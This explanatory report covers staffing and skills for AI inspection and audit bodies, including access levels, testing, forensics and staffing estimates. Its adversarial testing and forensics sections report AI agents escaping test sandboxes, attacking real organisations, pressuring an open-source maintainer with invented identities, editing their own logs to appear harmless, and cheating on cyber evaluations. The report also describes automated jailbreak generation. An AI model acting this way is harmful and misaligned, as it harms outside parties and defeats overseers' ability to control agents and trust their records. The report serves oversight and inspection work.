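# Personnel, Skills and Training for AI Inspection and Audit Bodies

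## What AI inspection and audit bodies do

AI inspection and audit bodies examine advanced AI systems and the companies that build them, so that others need not rely on the companies' own claims. Some are government institutes that test models before release. Others are regulators or private auditors, and a few have only been proposed in draft treaties. The field is young, and the European Union's powers to examine general-purpose AI models and fine their makers took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These bodies need staff with unusual skills, because the companies they examine hold much of the knowledge of how to test frontier models (the most capable models of their time).

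People in the field use the words evaluation, audit and inspection loosely, so it helps to fix them first.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. For instance, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyberattack skills of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with those of closed models, without giving any model a pass or fail. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

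An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. For example, New York City requires bias audits of the automated tools that employers use in employment decisions (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*). The criterion in these audits is non-discrimination, so measuring only how well a tool predicts job performance would be an evaluation but not an audit.

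The right of access sets inspections apart. Inspectors check whether an organisation or a state keeps to its obligations, and a party that refuses them access is usually in breach for that reason alone. After an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in 2002, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) went in and found Iran in violation of its treaty obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The right of access always has limits. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would permit inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

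The three overlap in practice. An inspector who suspects that a company has understated a model's hacking ability will have to run an evaluation to find out. European law also uses the word "evaluation" for a check that a company may not refuse, which is effectively an inspection.

### Three core tasks

Capability assessment measures what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. Most of the difficulty is in elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time to draw out the model's full ability. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers have tried hard to raise it.

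Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards here are the protections around a model, such as its training to refuse certain requests; in the nuclear field, the word means the IAEA's verification measures. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers may fail to find one even after many attempts simply because they ran out of ideas.

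Forensic analysis reconstructs past events or hidden facts from logs, code, model files, hardware and records. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The European Commission then asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Checking the companies' answers against the evidence would be forensic analysis.

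### Levels of access

How well anyone can do these tasks depends on what the developer or the law allows them to see. Casper and colleagues supply the usual terms for the different types of access.

With black-box access, testers send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They can run standard test sets, attack the model by hand, or try attacks they developed on another model. Casper and colleagues liken this to judging software without reading its source code. There are too many possible inputs to search, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

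White-box access gives testers the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the values the network computes as it runs) and its gradients (how much the output would shift if a given number changed slightly). Gradients make attacks much more efficient, because an attacking program can calculate which change to an input will push the model towards failure instead of guessing. Testers can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access and takes many forms. A common one shows the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.

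Developers who worry about handing over their most valuable file, the model's weights, can still give auditors a form of white-box access. With "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. Casper and colleagues, who use this term, compared techniques and found that it allows every attack and every interpretability method (a way of working out what goes on inside a network) that full white-box access does.

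Their fourth category, outside-the-box access, covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records, figures on how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff.

Access to a model and access to its developer's documents allow different kinds of audit work, and neither includes the other. An auditor who has the complete weights still needs documents to assess the training data and the developer's methods, and cannot attack a model using documents alone. This matters for hiring because the work also takes different skills, and someone who is excellent at gradient-based testing may be very poor at interviewing a nervous engineer.

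Inspectors who enter a data centre look at chips, cabling and buildings, and they learn little about what any model can do. Among other checks, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident cameras, so that nobody can secretly swap or divert chips, and a comparison of the building with its design, so that nobody can hide a second cluster in an undeclared room. Both ideas come from the IAEA. Physical access is attractive because it works with crude tools. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it can often stand in for verification technology that does not yet exist.

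An inspection team can count the chips in a data centre today, but nobody yet knows how to be confident that a determined owner has hidden nothing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor takes on trust. The first level is the peak of current practice, and they want the leading companies to reach the second soon. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, using short-notice site visits and even destructive tests of sample hardware.

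### Four kinds of body

State testing institutes have the closest working relations with developers but almost no power over them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its ministers. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. Both test models before release by agreement with the developer. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" and a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, both of which depend on companies that could withdraw them. Even so, Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the two institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed.

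The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces the provision that lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model, either directly or through independent experts it appoints. It may request access through an API (an interface for querying the model by program) or other technical means, including source code, and the provider must comply. Draft procedural rules included access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The final rules, which came into force on 10 August 2026, also protect the company by letting it see the file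 and comment in writing on preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million and restrict a model's access to the market. The AI Office answers to the Commission, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fines.

These powers are almost untried. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic written requests for information about the summer's breakouts, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. An inspectorate in that position needs legal expertise on jurisdiction before it needs technical skill in reading logs.

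Private and non-profit auditors may demand only what a contract gives them. The best known are METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive their users or developers. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual terms of such work as bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees, under which the developer has substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. An auditor of this kind answers to its own board and funders, and in an awkward way to the client. The authors want an "auditor of auditors" with the authority to revoke accreditation. (METR and Apollo staff are among those authors, so the paper's broader case for more auditing comes partly from people who would do the auditing.)

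Treaty inspectorates for AI have been proposed, but none exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) probably contains the most detailed design. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state would have to hand over all training code and give supervised access to all training data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would each have to give written approval. They would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they could not take any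 data or storage device out of the building.

The same treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they take roughly a week to reach 10²² operations. Anyone cheating with a cluster just under the limit would have to run it without interruption for at least two years to reach 10²⁴, where the banned range begins.

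The inspectors' technical body would answer to an Executive Council rather than to a minister or a client. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto over its decisions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. A more gradual proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), leaves data centre visits to a late trial phase. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with remote monitoring devices. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

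### Why weapons inspectors come into it

Nobody has yet run an AI inspectorate with full rights of entry, so most evidence about staffing one comes from four older bodies. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities and reports violations to the UN Security Council, but cannot punish violators itself. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has done similar work for chemical weapons since 1997, using a model borrowed from the IAEA. The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to oversee their destruction. Its successor, UNMOVIC, inspected Iraq from late 2002 until just before the invasion of March 2003.

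Like nuclear and chemical technology, AI has both civilian and military uses. Inspectors in all three fields therefore have to tell a lawful activity from a forbidden one that looks much the same, in front of hosts who have secrets to protect, some of them legitimate. Wasil and colleagues also note that the treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and that the Soviet Union ran a secret programme under it until defectors revealed it. AI differs from uranium in that an inspector can weigh uranium, whereas a thief can copy a model onto a few disks and leave the original in place. AI techniques also change much faster than enrichment plants do, so an inspector's knowledge becomes outdated sooner.

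None of these bodies is likely to employ every specialist it might need. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one auditor lacks the necessary range of skills. The American agency that carried out inspections under the nuclear arms treaties with Moscow trained its own inspectors. For each skill, an AI inspectorate will have to decide whether to keep it on staff, bring it in from outside when a case requires it, or train people in it.

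## The tasks of an AI inspection and the skills each one needs

Whether an inspectorate should hire, borrow or train depends on what each step of its work demands.

### Capability assessment

An assessment begins with choosing a threat specific enough to test. A team can build a test of whether a model can take over a company's network alone and without a password, but "Can the model hack?" is too vague. Choosing well takes someone who knows how real attackers or weapon-makers work and where they usually get stuck, because a model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger. Government testers have an advantage here. AISI argued in 2024 that state bodies are uniquely able to bring national-security information into their tests.

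Someone then has to build the test, and AISI's hardest hacking test so far, Zero Energy, shows how much work that can take. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) it has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that designing, building and securing it took five months. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists features including three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automatic protection on the computers. Building such a network requires people who defend company networks for a living,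 and few machine-learning researchers could do it. AISI had help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

Machine-learning engineers handle elicitation. They write the harness (the software that lets a model run commands and use tools), try different prompts, and decide how much computing the model may use. The computing limit can determine the result. GPT-6 Astra, one of two OpenAI models that beat Zero Energy, needed a median of 42.6 hours per success, so testers who stopped every run after a day would have recorded a failure at least half the time. AISI has also found that raising the limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. It published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025, although much of the skill is hard to write down.

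Scoring can take more than clerical skill, even when every answer is a number, because the reference answers may be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. More than thirty physicists supplied the problems, since no single physicist could have attempted more than a fraction of them. The team then compared each agent's answers with the physicists' own. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several problems wrong. When the team took these back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answers every time. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

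An assessor who trusted the answer key would have understated the model's ability, which in a dangerous field is a worse mistake than overstating it. Catching the faulty key required continued access to the people who wrote the questions. Astra's strength probably also helped. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed 23 of the 50 questions, and a faulty key would be much harder to spot among that many genuine failures. Chandra and colleagues found another flaw only after the final runs. Two of their questions had left a convention unspecified, so they widened the key to accept the conventions the agents had used.

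A statistician belongs on the team at this stage, mostly to stop the others from reading too much into small differences. Astra solved 49 problems with web access and 46 without it, and it solved nothing offline that it had missed online. Even if web access made no difference, three problems with different results would all favor the same setting one time in four. The physicists ran each agent only once per setting, to save time and money, and they warn readers about the uncertainty. AISI has released a tool that keeps repeating each test until its estimate settles.

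The last step is to judge what the score means. The scores on Zero Energy were clear. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on none. But the models had a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI meant them to start outside, on an attacker's machine with no passwords, and break in through the company's outward-facing computers. According to the technical report that Zorz quotes, an error in the range's router setup let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside, so they could reach protected internal services directly.

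A score of 12 out of 12 doesn't show whether that error was present, so interpreting it takes someone who can follow the route of the attack and knows which part the error made easier. The models still had to defeat the hardened internal services, and to do so they ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier range. The runs don't show whether they could also have got past the outer machines without the error. It also helped the models that AISI had switched off their safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, and that nobody was defending the network. A bigger budget or a human helper, though, might have made the attacks more effective. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. The head start from the error doesn't seem to undermine that conclusion, because real attackers often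 get their first foothold by other means, such as a stolen password. Judging this takes someone who knows real networks.

### Adversarial testing

Testers plan an adversarial test by first choosing which safeguard to attack, then deciding what sort of attacker to imitate and what would count as a failure. A filter that stops a curious teenager may do nothing against a funded group with months to spare, so a plan that does not specify the attacker produces unusable results. Experienced security testers will find this planning familiar.

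Attacking a model's safeguards used to favor people who were good at manipulative wording, but much of the work is now programming. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards across many different requests) against the best-defended systems. Writing and improving such programs is a job for machine-learning engineers, though someone still has to think of the kinds of attack the programs don't cover.

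Testers then have to confirm what they found. They repeat the attack from a fresh start, vary the request, and check that the output is really dangerous, because a model that stops refusing can still give confident but wrong answers. If the request was about chemistry, only a chemist can judge the output, and perhaps not every chemist can. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that on open-ended chemistry and biology questions, the best models scored up to 60% above a baseline set by experts with doctorates. An inspectorate will therefore need specialists in the exact topic, but will rarely need any one of them for more than a few days a year.

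Reporting a successful attack is delicate because a full account would show readers how to repeat it. The usual practice in software security is to tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish the type of weakness without the steps for exploiting it. In 2025, AISI and the NCSC examined how far this practice applies to AI safeguards. One difficulty is that developers can usually fix a software bug completely, whereas a reworded jailbreak may still work after they retrain the model. The report writer needs to know the technique well enough to judge which details would let a stranger reconstruct it.

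Testers also need to know how to contain the systems they test, as became clear in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

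AISI reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 went wrong in this way. These counts don't give the models' failure rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

The causes were mostly errors of judgement and security engineering. AISI had misconfigured some prompts, so the agent concluded that the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI had accepted open internet access when models were weaker and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. The activity began on 25 July, but staff noticed it only on 28 July, when a general security alarm detected traffic through the anonymity network Tor. An earlier hint came in April, when AISI reported that an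 agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed test environments) had named the organisation running it and identified a human operator, despite countermeasures.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing about two months after the incident, having tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring of test runs and reassessed how it designs them. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with help from the NCSC. A testing body therefore needs security engineers whose job is to monitor its own experiments before it can safely run the most important tests.

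### Forensic analysis

The incident also gave AISI its own forensic case. The first task was to preserve evidence, and within an hour of the alarm staff had ended every run and isolated the machines concerned. This work needs an experienced incident responder, because stopping a machine limits the damage but can also destroy evidence held only in its memory. Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all the runs, using programs to scan the transcripts and experts to analyse them by hand.

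Records of an AI system's activity can be misleading. When someone publicly challenged the Mythos 5 agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI had its own record of the run for comparison, but an inspector at a company may have only what the company provides. Whoever reads the logs therefore needs enough software engineering skill to notice what is missing, and should know which outside services hold copies.

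Establishing what an agent was trying to do is harder. AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, and in October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. Such work requires people who study model behaviour, a speciality that digital forensics has not needed before.

An inspector may also have to trace a model's origin. A company could submit a tamer model for testing than the one it deploys. Scher and Thiergart suggest running evaluations inside a protected part of the chip, so that both sides can confirm that the code and weights match those in deployment without revealing them. They add that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. An inspectorate would need hardware-security specialists to set up these evaluations. If it suspects that a company copied someone else's model, machine-learning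 researchers would look for similarities in the weights or shared oddities in the answers.

Accounting for computing use resembles a financial audit. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. They then check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. The margin for error is small. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At full speed, about 280,000 of those, or just under 4%, would be enough to reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban a run. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would need about 10%.

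The team needs an engineer who can predict, to within a few per cent, how fast a given job should run and how much power it should draw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this kind of modelling as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. Noticing a ledger entry that makes no sense takes a machine-learning engineer, although an accountant could keep the ledger.

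Interviews need the least equipment. The interviewer looks for accounts that conflict with each other or with the logs, so someone with technical knowledge should be in the room. Getting a hostile host to talk at all is a separate skill, and arms inspectors have long experience of it.

### Data-centre visits and stationed auditors

To inspect a data centre, the inspectorate needs people who can identify chips and their cabling, install tamper-evident cameras, and keep an accurate inventory of thousands of units. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes adding two kinds of device: taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. Both sides would have to vet these devices, since a tap that checks for a forbidden training run could also be used to steal the model. Inspectors pose the same security risk. A team therefore needs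 a security officer who can satisfy the host that no sensitive information leaves the building, and satisfy the inspectorate that the host hasn't tampered with the instruments.

The same paper sets out six largely independent ways to verify compliance, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These three could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, while the methods based on chips, taps and sensors will probably remain open to cheating until there is substantial further research. An inspectorate that had to start work next year would therefore have reason to hire interviewers and people who can handle whistleblowers before building a large hardware laboratory, even though the hardware methods may eventually be less prone to error.

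Another proposal is to station auditors permanently inside AI companies, with access to internal systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors who work full time at nuclear power plants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty includes a partial version of this, in which mid-sized training runs need approval from on-site inspectors.

The case for a resident inspector has grown stronger because much of the danger now arises before any release. After its summer incident, AISI warned that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority in internal research settings. A team that arrives shortly before a launch will miss months of internal use. It will also have little time to catch up. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the institute says there is often only a short window before release to learn as much as possible. A resident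 inspector would already know where the logs are and whom to ask.

A resident inspector should probably be a generalist who can read code and experiment records, gets on with people, and knows when to call in a specialist. The obvious risk is capture, since someone who spends three years among the same researchers will tend to adopt their idea of what is normal and may hope for a job there. Rotating the residents helps, but it loses their local knowledge. They would also have to relearn the place every few months, unlike resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

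### Does an assessor have to be as able as the assessed?

Some argue that AI inspection is harder to staff than nuclear inspection, and that more money would not fix this. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without knowing how to design one. On this view, someone assessing an AI model's capabilities must be as skilled as the people who built it, because the model's abilities appear only when a skilled person draws them out. If everyone with that skill works for the developers, nobody outside those companies can assess the models.

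A count of centrifuges sets an upper limit on how much uranium they can enrich in a year, because each machine of a known type has a limited output. A test score sets a lower limit on an AI system's ability because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, success proves that the system can do at least that much. An inspectorate that wants to declare a model safe needs an upper limit, and its testers can approach one only by trying at least as hard as the most skilled person who might later misuse the model.

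The results for GPT-6 Astra show how much a negative finding can depend on the test. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's later test, the same model broke into a hardened network in every run that finished. The two testers used different targets, and the router error helped the model in AISI's test, so the difference doesn't prove that Irregular did poor work. But anyone who had taken Irregular's finding as the limit of the model's abilities would have badly underestimated it.

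The argument is much weaker when a model succeeds, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The goal in Zero Energy was to recover a scrambled form of one administrator's password, so a tester who could never have broken into the network could still confirm a model's success by checking the string. AISI had not planted a way in, and its staff did not need to know of one to recognise that the models had found one.

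Such objective outcomes are of limited help, for two reasons. Some are only as reliable as the person who wrote the answer key, as the physicists found. A model can also reach a correct result in a way that doesn't demonstrate the ability being tested. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to examine how the model reached its results. According to Zorz, a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Even if nine-tenths of that was the model rereading its own earlier work, the rest would be more than five million words, which is too much for even the most skilled human assessor to read.

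AI models can save labour in finding security weaknesses, but using them can also increase the need for senior judgement. In 2026, AISI's engineers set frontier models to look for weaknesses in AISI's own research platform. One model found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data, using less than £150 of computing. The whole project used under £1,000 of computing. But when the models analysed source code, they also produced a great many reports of little value, and only the most experienced engineers could pick out the important ones. This analysis was easy to set up but took more human time than any other method the engineers tried.

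The strongest AI models that inspectors could use for help come from the companies under inspection. Scher and Thiergart consider using an AI system trusted by both sides to run evaluations, but they say this would require favourable developments in the technology.

The argument therefore holds in part. It is strongest where an inspectorate wants to rule out an ability and has no automatic check for it, and weak where there is clear evidence of success. Biology is a strong case, because testers cannot carry out a model's plan to see whether it works. An inspectorate also never has to match a whole company, only the small group there that elicits the model's abilities. A law could narrow the gap with that group by requiring developers to hand over their best harness and their own test results. The centrifuge comparison works well for hardware, because a count of chips also sets an upper limit,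 in this case on how much training their owner can do.

### How many people this takes

As a rough illustration, an inspectorate might cover five developers that each release four models a year. If three people spend three weeks testing each model in each of four risk fields, the testing would take 720 person-weeks a year.

5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 720 person-weeks a year

At 42 working weeks a year, that makes about 17 full-time staff. If they spend half their time building new tests and training, the number doubles to about 34.

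Two of these assumptions fit recent practice fairly well. OpenAI published its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a rate of nearly five releases a year. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin, and published its report on 1 December, about three weeks after testing began.

The weakest assumption is that staff spend half their time away from testing, because that share depends on how long a test stays useful. AISI spent thousands of hours building its test suites in its first year. Suppose that each field relies on one large test that takes five months (about 22 weeks) to build, as Zero Energy did, and that only three people build it. Building the test would take 66 person-weeks, while testing each release takes nine. Ignoring training, staff would spend equal time on building and testing if the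 test lasted for about seven releases. With 20 releases a year across the five developers, that would mean replacing the test about every four months.

| Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Half of all time goes to building and training | 34 |
| As above, but 8 developers instead of 5 | 55 |
| As above, but 5 people per field instead of 3 | 57 |
| Each large test lasts for 20 releases | 23 |
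| Each large test lasts for 7 releases | 35 |
| Each large test lasts for 2 releases | 80 |

*The second and third rows each change one assumption in the first row. The last three replace the half-time assumption with the cost of building tests and leave out training.*

How long a test stays useful matters most, because a government can decide how many developers to cover but not how soon a new model will make a test too easy. Two models beat the Zero Energy range the first time AISI tried them, and Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI can still use a beaten range to compare how quickly and cheaply models get through it, and weaker models will go on failing it for a while, but it can no longer show how much further the best models could go. The cost of running the models hardly matters by comparison. At the median price of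 $168 per success, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have come to about $2,000.

Staffing needs also peak well above the annual average. One release occupies 12 people for three weeks. A staff of 34 could handle two releases at once if most of those not working on the first stopped building tests. If all five developers released a model in the same month, the inspectorate would need 60 people. Each release takes 36 person-weeks, so if a developer allows one week instead of three, the inspectorate must either find 36 people at once or test less.

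These figures exclude forensic analysts, data-centre inspectors, lawyers, the engineers who keep the tests contained, and stationed auditors. Keeping two auditors stationed at each of the five developers all year round would take another 12 staff, if each person works 42 weeks a year.

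## Expertise learned by practice

Any estimate of staff numbers assumes people who already know the work. Some of their knowledge is in manuals, but some is tacit, meaning know-how that people pick up by practice or from other practitioners and cannot fully write down. An inspectorate can get manuals quickly, but it can get tacit knowledge only by hiring people who have it or by giving newcomers time to work alongside them. How much of the knowledge is tacit is disputed, and the answer matters a good deal for staffing.

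### Knowing without being able to tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can hold a wrong theory of balance and still ride well. On Polanyi's account, the rider relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and rides worse when concentrating on the movements themselves. He thought studies of motion could identify some of these movements and help in training, but that the learner would still have to find the knack of combining them.

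Recognition works in much the same way and is closer to what inspectors do. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thought this knowledge useless until they had practised applying it at the bedside. He also mentions Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of the man walking.

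The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, because someone kept it secret or never realised that others needed it. An evaluator who always resets the test machine between runs but has never thought to mention it has this kind of knowledge. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like a chemical weapons inspector's ability to take a clean sample in thick gloves and a sealed suit. Taber (2013) explains in a review of the book that collective tacit knowledge is located in a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. An inspector needs it to judge whether a two-hour wait for a door key is evasion or normal for that company.

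Each kind of knowledge is passed on differently. People can write down relational knowledge once they notice it, and they can learn most bodily skills through drill. Learning collective knowledge requires spending time with people who have it. AI inspection involves little bodily skill, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the other knowledge could be written down.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

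Collins's best-known evidence comes from a study of the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work at much above half that pressure. It was small and fairly cheap (£500 to £2,000), and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at the five North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how. The laser made a good test case because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

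Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in touch, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges, with people who had already built one. Two interviewees described failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

Laboratories often failed at first even after contact with a successful one, because the successful laboratory's scientists didn't know which features mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. A third filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins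 puts the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

The story is weaker evidence for unwritable knowledge than it first appears. One sentence, "the exact shape hardly matters", would have saved the six months. Some of the omissions were also deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Collins says he chose a new experimental technique, which nobody had learned as a student, because it was likely to illustrate his argument.

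Collins's findings about secrecy may be the most useful to inspectors. No laboratory refused visitors outright. Scientists answered the questions that visitors asked but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask left without the important details. Collins got them to admit to this tactic only through detailed technical questioning. But one laboratory showed him equipment that it had kept from a visiting scientist, presumably because Collins was not a competitor. AI inspectors could have the same advantage if they know enough to ask the right questions.

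*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case with a longer delay. Russian scientists measured how long sapphire keeps vibrating, and Western laboratories first repeated the measurements in 1999, about 20 years later and after several years of trying. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### Can a country forget how to design a bomb?

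Knowledge that exists only in practitioners can be lost when they die. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if nobody designed nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, a country that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them, whatever documents it had kept.

The fuller text in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratories' computer programs ran to as many as a million lines and still left out important physics, so designers needed judgement about when to trust the results. Interviewees said a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to put the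 craft into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for the idea that expertise is learned by practice. The original plan for Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had about 3,000 technical staff. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists still needed four years to make a near-copy. Britain took five years, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos.

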